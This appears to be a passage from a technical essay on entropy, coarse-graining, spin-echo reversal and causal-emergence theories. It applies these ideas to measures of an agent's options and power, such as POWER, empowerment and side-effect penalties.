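The first step follows from compatibility. The inequality holds because blurring never lowers the entropy, and the last step holds because the exact dynamics never changes it.

The proof applies only to compatible operations, so an agent with finer control can lower the entropy. Suppose all the gas in a box is momentarily in the left half. An agent that can insert a partition quickly enough can trap the gas there and then let it push the partition slowly across the box, which yields about 29 joules of work for 10^22 molecules at 300 kelvin. An agent without a fast partition gains nothing from where the gas happens to be. The gas's entropy is Nk log 2 lower for the first agent than for the second. Wallace writes that there is "no fact of the matter"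 about which entropy is correct, and that the agent's operations determine which one to use.

Wallace also imagines two boxes of different chlorine isotopes at the same temperature and pressure. An agent that can separate isotopes can obtain work by letting the gases mix. To an agent that cannot tell isotopes apart, an ordinary gas would seem to cool miraculously.

The agent at the far end of the scale can perform every operation the laws of mechanics allow. It can undo anything it does, and the exact entropy never changes. Even this agent must obey two older versions of the second law. Under Kelvin's version, no indefinitely repeatable process can extract energy as work from a single heat bath, a very large body at one temperature. Under Clausius's version, no such process can move heat from a colder bath to a hotter one without using energy.

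Wallace derives both from the reversibility of the laws. Of all the distributions with a given entropy, the thermal one has the lowest average energy. Since the agent's operations leave the exact entropy unchanged, they cannot take energy out of a body that starts in the thermal distribution. So some options are unavailable at every level of description. For example, the owner could not run her lamp forever on the warmth of the room, however skilled she was.

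### Order that only looks lost

In 1950, Erwin Hahn found a case in which order seems to disappear and then returns. Many atomic nuclei behave like small magnets, and in a magnetic field their axes rotate around the field's direction. If a radio pulse lines them up, they produce a signal together. But the field is slightly stronger in some places, so some nuclei rotate faster, their directions fan out, and the signal fades. After a time t, a second pulse flips the nuclei, which puts the faster ones behind by as much as they had been ahead. They then catch up, and at time 2t the nuclei are in line again and the signal returns as an echo.

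The second pulse undoes the fanning out caused by the uneven field, but not the loss of alignment caused by interactions between the spins. According to EPFL, the Swiss technical university, the strength of the echo in simple cases is e^(−2t/T₂) times that of the original signal, where t is the time between the pulses and T₂ describes how fast the interactions destroy the alignment. If the second pulse comes after half of T₂, 37% of the signal returns.

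Just before the second pulse, someone who measures only the total signal cannot tell this sample from one whose spins point in random directions. But the pulse produces an echo in this sample and none in the random one. A measure of options that put both samples in one macrostate would therefore be wrong for someone with a suitable radio transmitter and right for someone without one, even though the samples look the same to both people. This is good evidence that the level should depend on which operations the agent can perform, not on how the samples look.

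Physicists disagree about how remarkable the echo is. Robertson has presented it as a realisation of Loschmidt's idea of reversing every molecular motion. Jeener (2023), in *More on the demons of thermodynamics*, replies that Hahn's spins did not interact with each other and that his explanation implies no violation of the second law. Jeener's reply is compatible with Wallace's view that the pulse lowers the entropy only relative to a coarse description. If the description also records where each nucleus sits in the field, we can tell from its position how far it has turned, and the fanning out does not raise the entropy.

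Reversing interactions is harder. *Quantum analogues of exponential sensitivity* (2026) credits Rhim, Pines and Waugh with the "magic echo", a technique for reversing the forces between spins. Some of those involved called it a Loschmidt demon. In *Error-resilient Reversal of Quantum Chaotic Dynamics Enabled by Scramblons*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reversed the interactions in a powder of adamantane, a compound with 16 hydrogen nuclei in each molecule. They used radio pulses to make the interactions between the nuclei adjustable, let the sample evolve, and then switched to pulses that reversed the sign of the interactions. The reversal was imperfect because the pulses had small additional effects, a few percent of the main interaction, that did not change sign.

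The signal that came back fitted the formula

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{(1 + a e^{\kappa t})^{2\Delta}},$$

where t is the time before the reversal, a measures how imperfect the reversal is, and κ and Δ are positive constants. A perfect reversal has a = 0 and returns the whole signal. Otherwise the error grows exponentially, and the signal is largely gone once ae^(κt) is well above 1. The reversal therefore works for a time of about ln(1/a)/κ. Halving the imperfection extends this by only (ln 2)/κ, however good the equipment already is.

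Despite the title, the sample did not recover from its errors. The method fits the formula to the data, then sets *a* to zero to calculate what a perfect reversal would have produced. This is useful for studying chaos, but it does not restore the original state.

*Operational inaccessibility and the arrow of time in chaotic quantum systems* (2025) casts doubt on better equipment as a solution. It reports that in three decades of experiments, echoes decayed at a rate that did not depend on the size of the imperfections, and it concludes that the imperfections do not drive the irreversibility. The adamantane formula suggests a less pessimistic reading. Long after the error has taken over, F falls in proportion to e^(−2Δκt), a rate that does not contain a. But a smaller value of a delays the start of the fall, so finer control would still give the agent more time.

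*Time reversal of complex evolution on a quantum computer* (Kourehpaz and Shepelyansky, 2026) simulated a reversal with 25 qubits. The qubits were driven by regular pulses and interacted between them. Within about five pulses, the entropy rose from zero to nearly its maximum of 25 bits. After 30 pulses, the protocol reversed the sign of the pulses and lengthened the gaps between them. The longer gaps undo the interactions without changing their sign, because the effect of the interactions repeats after a full cycle, just as moving a clock's hour hand forward eleven hours leaves it where moving it back one hour would. After 30 more pulses, the entropy was zero again.

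The simulated reversal tolerated small errors in every pulse and interaction, but if a single qubit flipped at the turning point, the original state did not return at all.

The ability to reverse a process can also extend what an agent can sense. In *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025), Google Quantum AI and collaborators ran many random circuits on a 103-qubit processor and measured how much a signal varied from circuit to circuit. A signal that hardly varies carries almost no information about the circuit. With direct measurement, the variation fell below 0.01 by the ninth cycle of operations. With repeated time reversal, it was still above 0.01 after 20 cycles. The details were present in both cases, but experimenters could read them only if they could run the process backwards.

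### The price of finer control

Wallace distinguishes two kinds of Maxwell's demon. The first lowers the entropy defined by a particular coarse-graining, as any operation incompatible with that coarse-graining can. His example is the spin echo. The second would violate Kelvin's or Clausius's statement of the second law and could run the electrical grid on the warmth of the air, but one-to-one laws make it impossible.

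Maxwell's original demon, which sorts molecules, is possible, but like Bennett's version, it fills its memory as it works. Wallace points out that a memory in a known state is equivalent to a body at absolute zero, and that the demon is a complicated way of running a heat engine between the gas and this cold body. The demon can run only until the memory is, in thermodynamic terms, as warm as the gas, so it cannot start if the memory is already that warm.

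Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a general limit on this kind of control, which they published in 2004. Let X be the initial state of the world, A the agent's action and Y the final state. A blind agent, which acts without observing X, can lower the entropy by at most some amount ΔH_blind, whatever the initial distribution. For any agent,

$$H(X) - H(Y) \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A),$$

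where I(X;A) is the information about the state that the agent's choice of action reflects. The proof is short if every action is a bijection:

$$H(Y) \ge H(Y \mid A) = H(X \mid A) = H(X) - I(X;A).$$

The equality in the middle holds because, once the action is known, each final state comes from exactly one initial state. In such a world, a blind agent cannot lower the entropy, and each bit of reduction requires at least one bit of information. The agent with 100 swaps, which needed 6.6 bits to get from a dead state to a live one, reaches this limit exactly. It starts with 1,000 equally likely dead states and ends with ten equally likely live ones, so the entropy falls by about 6.6 bits, from 9.97 to 3.32.

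An agent often gets less from its information. Suppose a computer picks a random five-bit string and a player enters a guess. The output is 00000 if the guess is right and the computer's string if it is wrong. A player who sees none of the string can still lower the entropy of the output from 5 bits to 4.94, because the game merges states. Seeing one bit lowers the entropy to 4.85, seeing four lowers it to 2.83, and seeing all five lowers it to zero. The last bit therefore reduces the entropy more than the first four together.

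Hahn's pulse is consistent with the theorem even though nobody has to measure a single spin, because the theorem limits reductions in exact entropy, and the exact entropy of the fanned-out spins was low throughout. Like turning Kac's ring backwards, the pulse works only if the system has the right history and nothing disturbs it in the meantime.

Control alone does not give a sensible level either. A prisoner with 1,000 coins can lay them out as heads or tails in 2^1000 ways, which gives him 1,000 bits of empowerment, but he still cannot leave his cell. The available operations also change as technology improves. Nobody could have produced a spin echo in 1850, so under a measure based on the operations of that time, the signal loss that a spin echo reverses would have counted as permanent. The definition of a measure should therefore specify whose operations it includes and at what date.

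### Influencing and being influenced

An agent's signals limit how much it can control and respond to at the same time. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions, the reverse of empowerment. They measure both with directed information, which counts only the influence of earlier signals on later ones. For a sequence of actions A and a sequence of observations O, the two directions add up to the mutual information:

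$$I(A;O) = I(A \to O) + I(O \to A).$$

Over any period, the number of possible signals limits this total, so an agent cannot maximize both empowerment and plasticity at once. In one of their examples, a mouse walks along a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on, so the mouse has something new to respond to at every step but no control. In the last room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from seeing it. The rooms in between offer some control and some new information. An agent that sought only empowerment would go to the last room and learn nothing there, although it needs observations to use its control well.

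The equation that Abel and colleagues call a conservation law is unrelated to the conservation of information in physics. It holds for any two sequences of signals, including those in a world that merges states. The total it describes can also change, because a dead agent exchanges no signals and both terms are then zero. The choice register, though, still has N different futures after the agent dies.

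By their definition, plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment, because the agent's actions already fix what it will observe. They suggest that this would change if plasticity measured influence on the agent's memory or beliefs instead. An agent that remembers only its last five observations may be unable to predict even a deterministic world, so it could still learn from it. As with List's forking histories, the uncertainty exists only relative to a description that omits some details.

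### What the agent wants

ofer proposed solving the problem of overly detailed states with a simplicity prior over goals. Under such a prior, a reward function has more weight the shorter its description. A common choice is a weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a description of ℓ bits. An arbitrary goal about a log of n yes-or-no actions takes about n bits to describe, so each such goal has very little weight. A goal that ignores the log does not have to pay for those bits.

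Turner was not convinced that a simplicity prior would have the effect ofer wanted, because many simple goals depend on the action history. For example, a goal could give a reward of 1 if the action log begins with a particular short sequence and 0 otherwise. By contrast, Turner thought it hard to write a reward over Pac-Man game states that makes the best policy start by circling the level anticlockwise. ofer answered that most goals about the log are still complicated, and that the log is no more special than any other small object in the world. Turner did not object to using a simplicity prior in the definition of POWER, but wanted an argument that it would make most goals favour survival.

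The split death state shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that a share q of the total weight belongs to goals that treat all 1,000 dead states alike, and the rest to goals that give each state an independent reward. Death is then best with probability

$$\frac{q}{4} + (1-q)\,\frac{1000}{1003}.$$

This is 0.32 for q = 0.9 and 0.26 for q = 0.99. It falls below one half once q exceeds about two-thirds. So the prior can include strange goals as long as it gives them a small enough share.

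Whether it does so is harder to say than ofer's argument suggests. A goal that assigns an arbitrary value of 0 or 1 to each dead state needs a table of 1,000 bits, so its weight is at most about 2^(−1000). But there are 2^1000 such tables, so their total weight depends only on the length of the instruction that introduces the table. If this instruction takes 20 bits, their total weight is about one in a million. Goals of the kind Turner described, which are short and still depend on the log, could easily have more weight.

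The length of a description also depends on the language. "Keep the letter" is short in English but very long in a language with terms only for the coordinates of atoms, like the one ofer used for the states of an Earth-like model. A prior based on that language might give more weight to goals about single atoms than to goals about letters. Getting sensible weights requires choosing a vocabulary first, which is close to choosing a level.

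Goals alone also cannot give an agent abilities. A prisoner who wants only to stay in his cell has all he wants, but he has no more power than the other prisoners. If the letter's owner came to care about the exact position of every flake of ash, many more states would matter to her, but she would be no better able to reach them.

The table applies the three criteria to the owner's situation.

| Difference | Can she sense it? | Can she choose between the two? | Does she care? |
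|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or ash | Yes | Only while the letter exists | Yes |
| Two patterns drawn in the ash | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Winning or losing lottery number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Original letter or perfect copy | No | Only while the original exists | Perhaps |
| Two positions of one air molecule | No | No | No |

A measure of her options should count the difference between letter and ash, but not the patterns or the lottery. To do this, it must take into account both what she can control and what she wants. The case for using what she can sense is weaker. If she cares about having the original, she loses something when it burns, even if someone replaces it with a copy she could never detect. What she can sense still matters because it affects what she can reliably bring about. For example, if she cannot tell the original from the copy, she may throw away the original by mistake.

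For a side-effect penalty such as relative reachability, the relevant goals are those of the people affected, not the agent's. A robot that breaks a vase may have no use for vases and no sensor that can detect one, but the penalty is meant to protect the people who do care about the vase. Measuring the harm the robot does may therefore require a different set of macrostates than measuring its power, even in the same room.

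## Setting the level by the dynamics alone

Senses, abilities and wants differ between agents, so a level of description based on them differs too. A level that followed from the laws of motion alone would be the same for everyone. Robertson's test of autonomy suggests that such a level might exist. Under this test, a good grouping leaves out only details irrelevant to how the remaining variables evolve. Several exact criteria develop this idea, but in a reversible world they select either too many levels or the wrong one.

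### Groupings with their own laws

The simplest criterion is lumpability. A grouping of states is lumpable if all states in the same group have the same probability of moving to any given group at the next step. Someone who knows only the current group can then predict the next group as well as someone who knows the exact state.

Suppose a marker has a position x on a ring of four places, numbered 0 to 3, and a hidden bit y is 0 or 1. This gives eight microstates. Compare two laws, counting around the ring so that 3 + 1 = 0:

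$$\text{steady: } (x,y)\mapsto(x+1,\,1-y), \qquad \text{gated: } (x,y)\mapsto(x+y,\,y).$$

Both laws are bijections. Under the steady law, the marker advances by one place whatever y is, so grouping the microstates by x is lumpable. Under the gated law, a marker at 0 moves to 1 if y = 1 and stays at 0 if y = 0, so x alone does not determine its next value and the same grouping is not lumpable. Reversibility alone therefore does not determine whether a grouping is lumpable.

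The same law can have several lumpable groupings. Under the steady law, 16 of the 4,140 ways to group the eight microstates are lumpable. These include keeping all eight separate, keeping only x, keeping only whether x is even, and putting all eight in a single group.

Lumpability also prevents groups from merging in any finite world with a bijective law. All the members of a group must move to the same group, so the law acts as a map on the groups. Every microstate has a predecessor, so every group has one too. The map therefore reaches every group, and because there are finitely many groups, it is a permutation. If an outside agent has several bijective actions and the grouping is lumpable under each, the measures of options therefore become flat over long horizons, just as they do for microstates.

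The grouping into desk, drawer and ash fails the test of exact lumpability. If "burn" is a bijection on microstates that turns every letter into ash, a tiny fraction of the ash microstates must turn back into letters, so the ash microstates do not all move to the same group. The grouping fails because of rare returns that a sensible measure of options ignores.

### Levels that work like software

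*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares self-contained levels to software. When a computer adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the spins of the electrons in its transistors. The paper defines three kinds of closure for a coarse process Z derived from a detailed process X.

Informational closure means that the past of X predicts the future of Z no better than the past of Z does. Causal closure means that every difference in the past of X that matters to the future of Z is visible in the past of Z. The simplest predictive model of a process treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions. Computational closure means that grouping the states of X's simplest model gives Z's simplest model. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that, if Z depends only on the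 current state of X, both imply computational closure. Computational closure does not always imply the other two.

These definitions let an observer use the whole history of Z, so they are easier to satisfy than lumpability. Under the gated law, x alone is not lumpable, but an observer who watches the marker for one step can infer y from whether it moved. So x is informationally closed, but its predictive model needs separate states for a moving and a stationary marker at each of the four positions, and these eight states correspond to the eight microstates.

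In a finite world that follows a single permutation, every grouping is closed in this sense, so closure with unlimited memory does not narrow down the levels in the sealed room. Such a world repeats itself exactly, so a complete record of "letter or ash" going back forever would determine which of the two there is at any later time. An observer would need records as long as the recurrence time to use this, and the predictive model could have as many states as there are microstates.

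In general, the closed groupings form a lattice, an ordering in which any two groupings have a finest common coarsening and a coarsest common refinement. The lattice runs from the full microscopic description to a single group that contains everything. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a random walker on a network of tightly connected communities. With two communities of ten nodes and three of twenty, three descriptions of the walker each have their own laws: which of the 80 nodes it is on, which of the five communities it is in, and only whether that community is small or large.

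A closed level can also be uninteresting. If part of the system is pure noise, a description of the noise alone is closed, because nothing helps to predict it. Two exact copies of a process also count as two closed levels. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare the predictive models instead of the groupings. The noise has a trivial one-state model, and the copies share a model. This removes duplicates but leaves several levels. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the field, also finds it unclear how closure relates to the idea that emergence involves something new.

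### What randomness changes

A lumpable level can have a preferred direction if the detailed description includes randomness. In the Ehrenfest model, a standard toy model of diffusion, n molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule changes chambers with probability q. Rosas and colleagues use the known result that the number of molecules in the left chamber is lumpable, because which molecules are there doesn't affect how the number is likely to change.

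When all 40 molecules are on the left, the chance that one leaves at the next step is q. Once it has left, the chance that it returns at the next step is only q/40. The count therefore tends towards an even split, and the level of description that tracks only the count has exact laws of its own.

But the randomness needs a source. Suppose the microstate includes a long list that fixes which molecule moves at each step. The evolution is then deterministic, but the count is no longer lumpable, because two microstates with the same count can have different next entries on their lists. The old probabilities still hold if the lists start out random, and mathematicians call this weak lumpability. Assuming that the lists start out random is a form of the typicality assumption used in the study of entropy, and it concerns the initial conditions rather than the laws.

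### Effective information

Causal emergence, a theory that Erik Hoel and co-authors introduced in 2013, gives each level a score and selects the level with the highest. The score is effective information, which measures how sharply causes fix effects. To calculate it, one sets the system to each of its n states with equal probability and finds the mutual information between this state and the next:

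$$EI = H(\text{next state}) - H(\text{next state}\mid\text{present state}).$$

Effective information is high if each state has a predictable effect and different states have different effects. Causal emergence occurs when a coarser level has more effective information than the finest one.

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson describes Hoel's argument using eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. The effective information is about 0.54 bits, because the next state is nearly always state 1. Grouping states 1 to 7 into A and calling state 8 B gives two states, each of which leads to itself. The effective information is then one bit, so the coarser level scores higher.

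A coarser level can't score higher than the detailed one if the detailed law is a permutation. When all N states are equally likely, so are their successors, which gives H(next state) = log₂ N. Each state has only one possible successor, so the other term is zero. The detailed level therefore scores log₂ N, the highest possible for N states. Any coarser level has fewer states and so a lower maximum.

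| States in the ring example | Steady law (bits) | Gated law (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 3 | 3 |
| x only | 2 | 1 |
| y only | 1 | 1 |

Effective information reflects the difference between the two laws, since x scores 2 bits when it has its own law and 1 bit when it does not. But the finest level scores highest under both laws, as it would in the sealed room, where measures of options don't work.

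The score also penalizes the level at which the fire is a loss. In the three-state graph of the letter, burning leads to ash from every state, so the effective information of "burn" is zero. The theory calls this merging of states degeneracy. It reduces the owner's options, and it also lowers the level's score.

### Arguments about the score

Aaronson objects that the gain in the eight-state example comes from a change in the weights. If the eight microstates are equally likely, A has probability 7/8 and B has probability 1/8. With these weights, the coarser level also has 0.54 bits, so the gain disappears. More generally, if the weights match, knowing the microstate always gives at least as much predictive power as knowing the group, because the microstate determines the group.

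Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) argues for weighting the states of each level equally, because if a group's weight depended on its number of microstates, the strength of the causal link between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contained. This is a good reason when the states are options, since someone deciding whether to post a letter or burn it does not weight the two by their microstates. But Aaronson is right that the coarser level then scores higher because it answers a different question, not because it contains more information. In a reversible deterministic world, the finest level scores highest with either choice of weights.

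In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object to groups whose members have different effects. Total cholesterol, for example, combines two kinds of lipid. If these had opposite effects on the heart, the effect of raising the total would depend on the mixture. Hoel's original theory avoids the ambiguity by averaging equally over the microstates in a group. Eberhardt and Lee call this averaging ad hoc and write that if one microstate keeps an animal alive and another kills it, the average leaves it "half-dead".

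One of their examples seems too strict. It merges seven states that lead to one another with different probabilities, but all seven are certain to stay within the group. The grouping is therefore lumpable, and someone who cares only about the groups loses nothing by merging the states.

Their other objection, that the order of operations can matter, is stronger, as the gated law illustrates. Because y never changes, a marker that starts at 0 is at either 0 or 2 after two steps, never at 1. If one averages over y, however, the marker seems to have an even chance of staying or advancing at each step, which would put it at 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A level can therefore have a well-defined score even when its predictions are wrong.

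### Closeness to a permutation

In *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024) developed a version that doesn't require searching through groupings. They write the law as a matrix of transition probabilities and calculate its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks space along certain perpendicular directions. They call a law dynamically reversible if its matrix has an inverse that is also a matrix of transition probabilities, and they prove that only permutations qualify.

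Their measure of approximate reversibility, in its simplest form, is the sum of the singular values:

$$\Gamma = \sigma_1+\sigma_2+\dots+\sigma_N.$$

Every singular value of a permutation matrix is 1, so Γ reaches its maximum, N. Effective information and log Γ both reach their maximum, log N, for permutations, and the two were strongly correlated in most of the numerical tests.

A singular value of zero indicates redundancy, so Zhang and colleagues measure emergence by how much discarding the zeros raises the average singular value. Aaronson's eight-state example has two nonzero singular values, √7 and 1. The average of all eight singular values is 0.46, and the average of the two nonzero ones is 1.82, a gain of 1.37. A permutation has no zero singular values, so its gain is always zero.

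Zhang and colleagues describe causal emergence as the search for a reversible coarse description of an irreversible process. Measuring lost options instead requires a coarse description that is irreversible even though the underlying process is reversible.

### Hoel's revised theory

Effective information favours fine levels partly because they have more states. Hoel's 2025 theory removes this advantage by dividing by log₂ n, where n is the number of states, which gives a score between 0 and 1. It also discards groupings that do not match the detailed dynamics, which answers much of Eberhardt and Lee's criticism. The theory follows a path from fine to coarse groupings and credits each level with its gain over the one before, rather than choosing a single best level. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) extends the calculation to a lattice of groupings.

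One of Hoel's examples has two groups of four states, and each state leads at random to any of the four in its own group. The effective information is one bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so there is no emergence under the old theory. Under the new one, the states score 1/3 and the groups score 1, so grouping raises the score. Hoel then makes each state more and more likely to lead to itself. When each state is certain to do so, the law is a permutation, the states also score 1, and the gain from grouping is zero.

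Each group always leads to itself, so the two behave identically throughout, and only the movement inside them changes. The gain therefore depends on how much randomness lies below the level, and it disappears if a complete deterministic account replaces that randomness.

In the ring example, x scores 1 under the steady law, the same as the eight microstates, and 1/2 under the gated law. So under the revised theory, x no longer scores lower for having fewer states. But grouping never produces a gain in a finite world whose law is a permutation, because every lumpable grouping there also follows a permutation and scores 1. Under Hoel's rule, a tie goes to the level with the least grouping, which is again the finest.

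Hoel accepts that emergence vanishes for a permutation, but considers this case remote from the causal models scientists use. A permutation's certainty might be possible only in a closed model of the whole universe, and Hoel argues that causation disappears there too, because nobody outside can intervene. If physics contains real randomness, chaotic systems can amplify it, so even a very detailed model might not be a permutation.

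This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a tool for ordinary models. But it doesn't help us find a level for the sealed room, because an ordinary model of the room already leaves out the molecules that would make it deterministic. The theory can compare levels above that starting point, but the modeller has to choose the starting point without the theory's help.

### Near enough to closed

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, compare these theories using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. They treat emergence as an improvement in a chosen attribute that comes from an allowed move to a coarser description. The attribute can be predictive efficiency, effective information or approximate reversibility. The best grouping depends on the attribute and on which groupings are allowed, and several may be equally good.

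Liu and Zhang reduced an irregular polygon with 81 corners to one with nine by averaging neighbouring corners. The polygon's distance from perfect rotational symmetry rose from 7.16 to 7.84, while its distance from dihedral symmetry, which includes reflections, fell from 0.53 to 0.04. Whether symmetry "emerged" therefore depends on which attribute one prefers to measure, and they write that category theory gives no way to choose.

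They also define approximate closure, which the grouping into letter and ash could still satisfy. A grouping is approximately closed if the largest mismatch between what the detailed law does and what the coarse law predicts, over a chosen class of states or distributions, stays within a tolerance.

For the coarse law "ash stays ash", the mismatch depends on which distributions the class includes. It is maximal if the class includes every exact microstate, because a few of them turn back into a letter. It is smaller than any practical tolerance if the class includes only distributions spread evenly over all the ash microstates. The evenly spread distribution is a natural choice because a bijection preserves it, but leaving out the exceptional microstates is still an assumption about what to expect.

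A level at which burning a letter is irreversible can therefore satisfy approximate closure, but so do many other levels. "Letter or ash", "letter with its last line intact, damaged letter, or ash" and "a room containing these atoms" may all have reliable laws over a given period. We can learn from the dynamics that each level is usable, but not how many options the letter's owner has.

### What matters far away

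In a comment on the POWER work, John Wentworth proposed looking at how different parts of the world influence each other. In Turner and colleagues' models, each state describes the entire world. Wentworth would prefer a network of variables, with arrows showing influence and some nodes where an agent makes a choice.

Wentworth's central idea is that an agent can control many nearby variables, but only a few of them, or a short summary of them, affect anything far away. In a strategy game, for example, players can create, destroy and move units and buildings, so over a long game their resources matter more than each unit's current position. Agents that want different things far away will therefore compete for the same few variables nearby. The world, rather than any agent's goals, determines whether such variables exist.

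One can turn this into a measure of power. Let f be the coarsest grouping of nearby states that keeps all the information about the far-away part:

$$P(\text{far}\mid\text{near}) = P(\text{far}\mid f(\text{near})).$$

An agent's power could then be its empowerment over f, the number of bits it can control in the summary. Rosas and colleagues use a similar construction, grouping detailed histories by what they imply for the future of a coarse process.

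Unlike the counts of total futures, this measure can vary under a reversible law. Suppose an agent controls three nearby bits, and a distant bit flips if an odd number of them are 1. The law doesn't change the nearby bits, so it is a bijection. The agent can set the nearby bits in eight ways, but these produce only two outcomes for the distant bit, so the agent has one bit of power. An agent that controls one of the three and knows the other two has the same power. If two agents control one each, whichever acts last determines the outcome, so they have a reason to compete even if they want different things. Under a different bijection, which swaps the three nearby bits with three distant ones, an agent that controls all three nearby bits would have three bits of power.

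The measure also gives the dead agent in the seven-bit system zero bits, as it should, because its choice bits affect nothing outside. In the letter example, suppose the far-away variable is what the owner's brother abroad will read next month. It depends on the words of the letter and on whether she posts it, but not on how the fibres in the paper are arranged. After the fire, if she doesn't remember the words, nothing she does with the ash will let him read them.

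The example works because "what her brother will read" is already a coarse description. The complete microstate of a distant place can depend on very small details nearby. Bennett's billiard balls show how far such influences reach, since the gas around other stars would soon randomise their paths. If every distant molecule counts, the short summary may have to include almost everything. Wentworth's proposal therefore needs a level of description for the distant part before it can provide one for the nearby part.

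The result also depends on which distant part one chooses. The letter may strongly affect what the brother reads but hardly affect next month's weather in his city. Wentworth's claim that a few variables matter to nearly everything distant seems plausible for money, fuel or the blank memory of a reversible computer, which have many uses. It is less plausible for a private letter, although losing the letter still removes options.

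Turner welcomed the proposal as an explanation of which features of a world produce POWER, but qualified the claim about what agents want. An agent with distant goals cares about the summary only if it cares about something the summary affects, and an agent that values all outcomes equally does not care about it. Goals can also be local. If the owner wants only to reread the letter at her desk tonight, the fire removes that option even if it makes no difference to anything far away.
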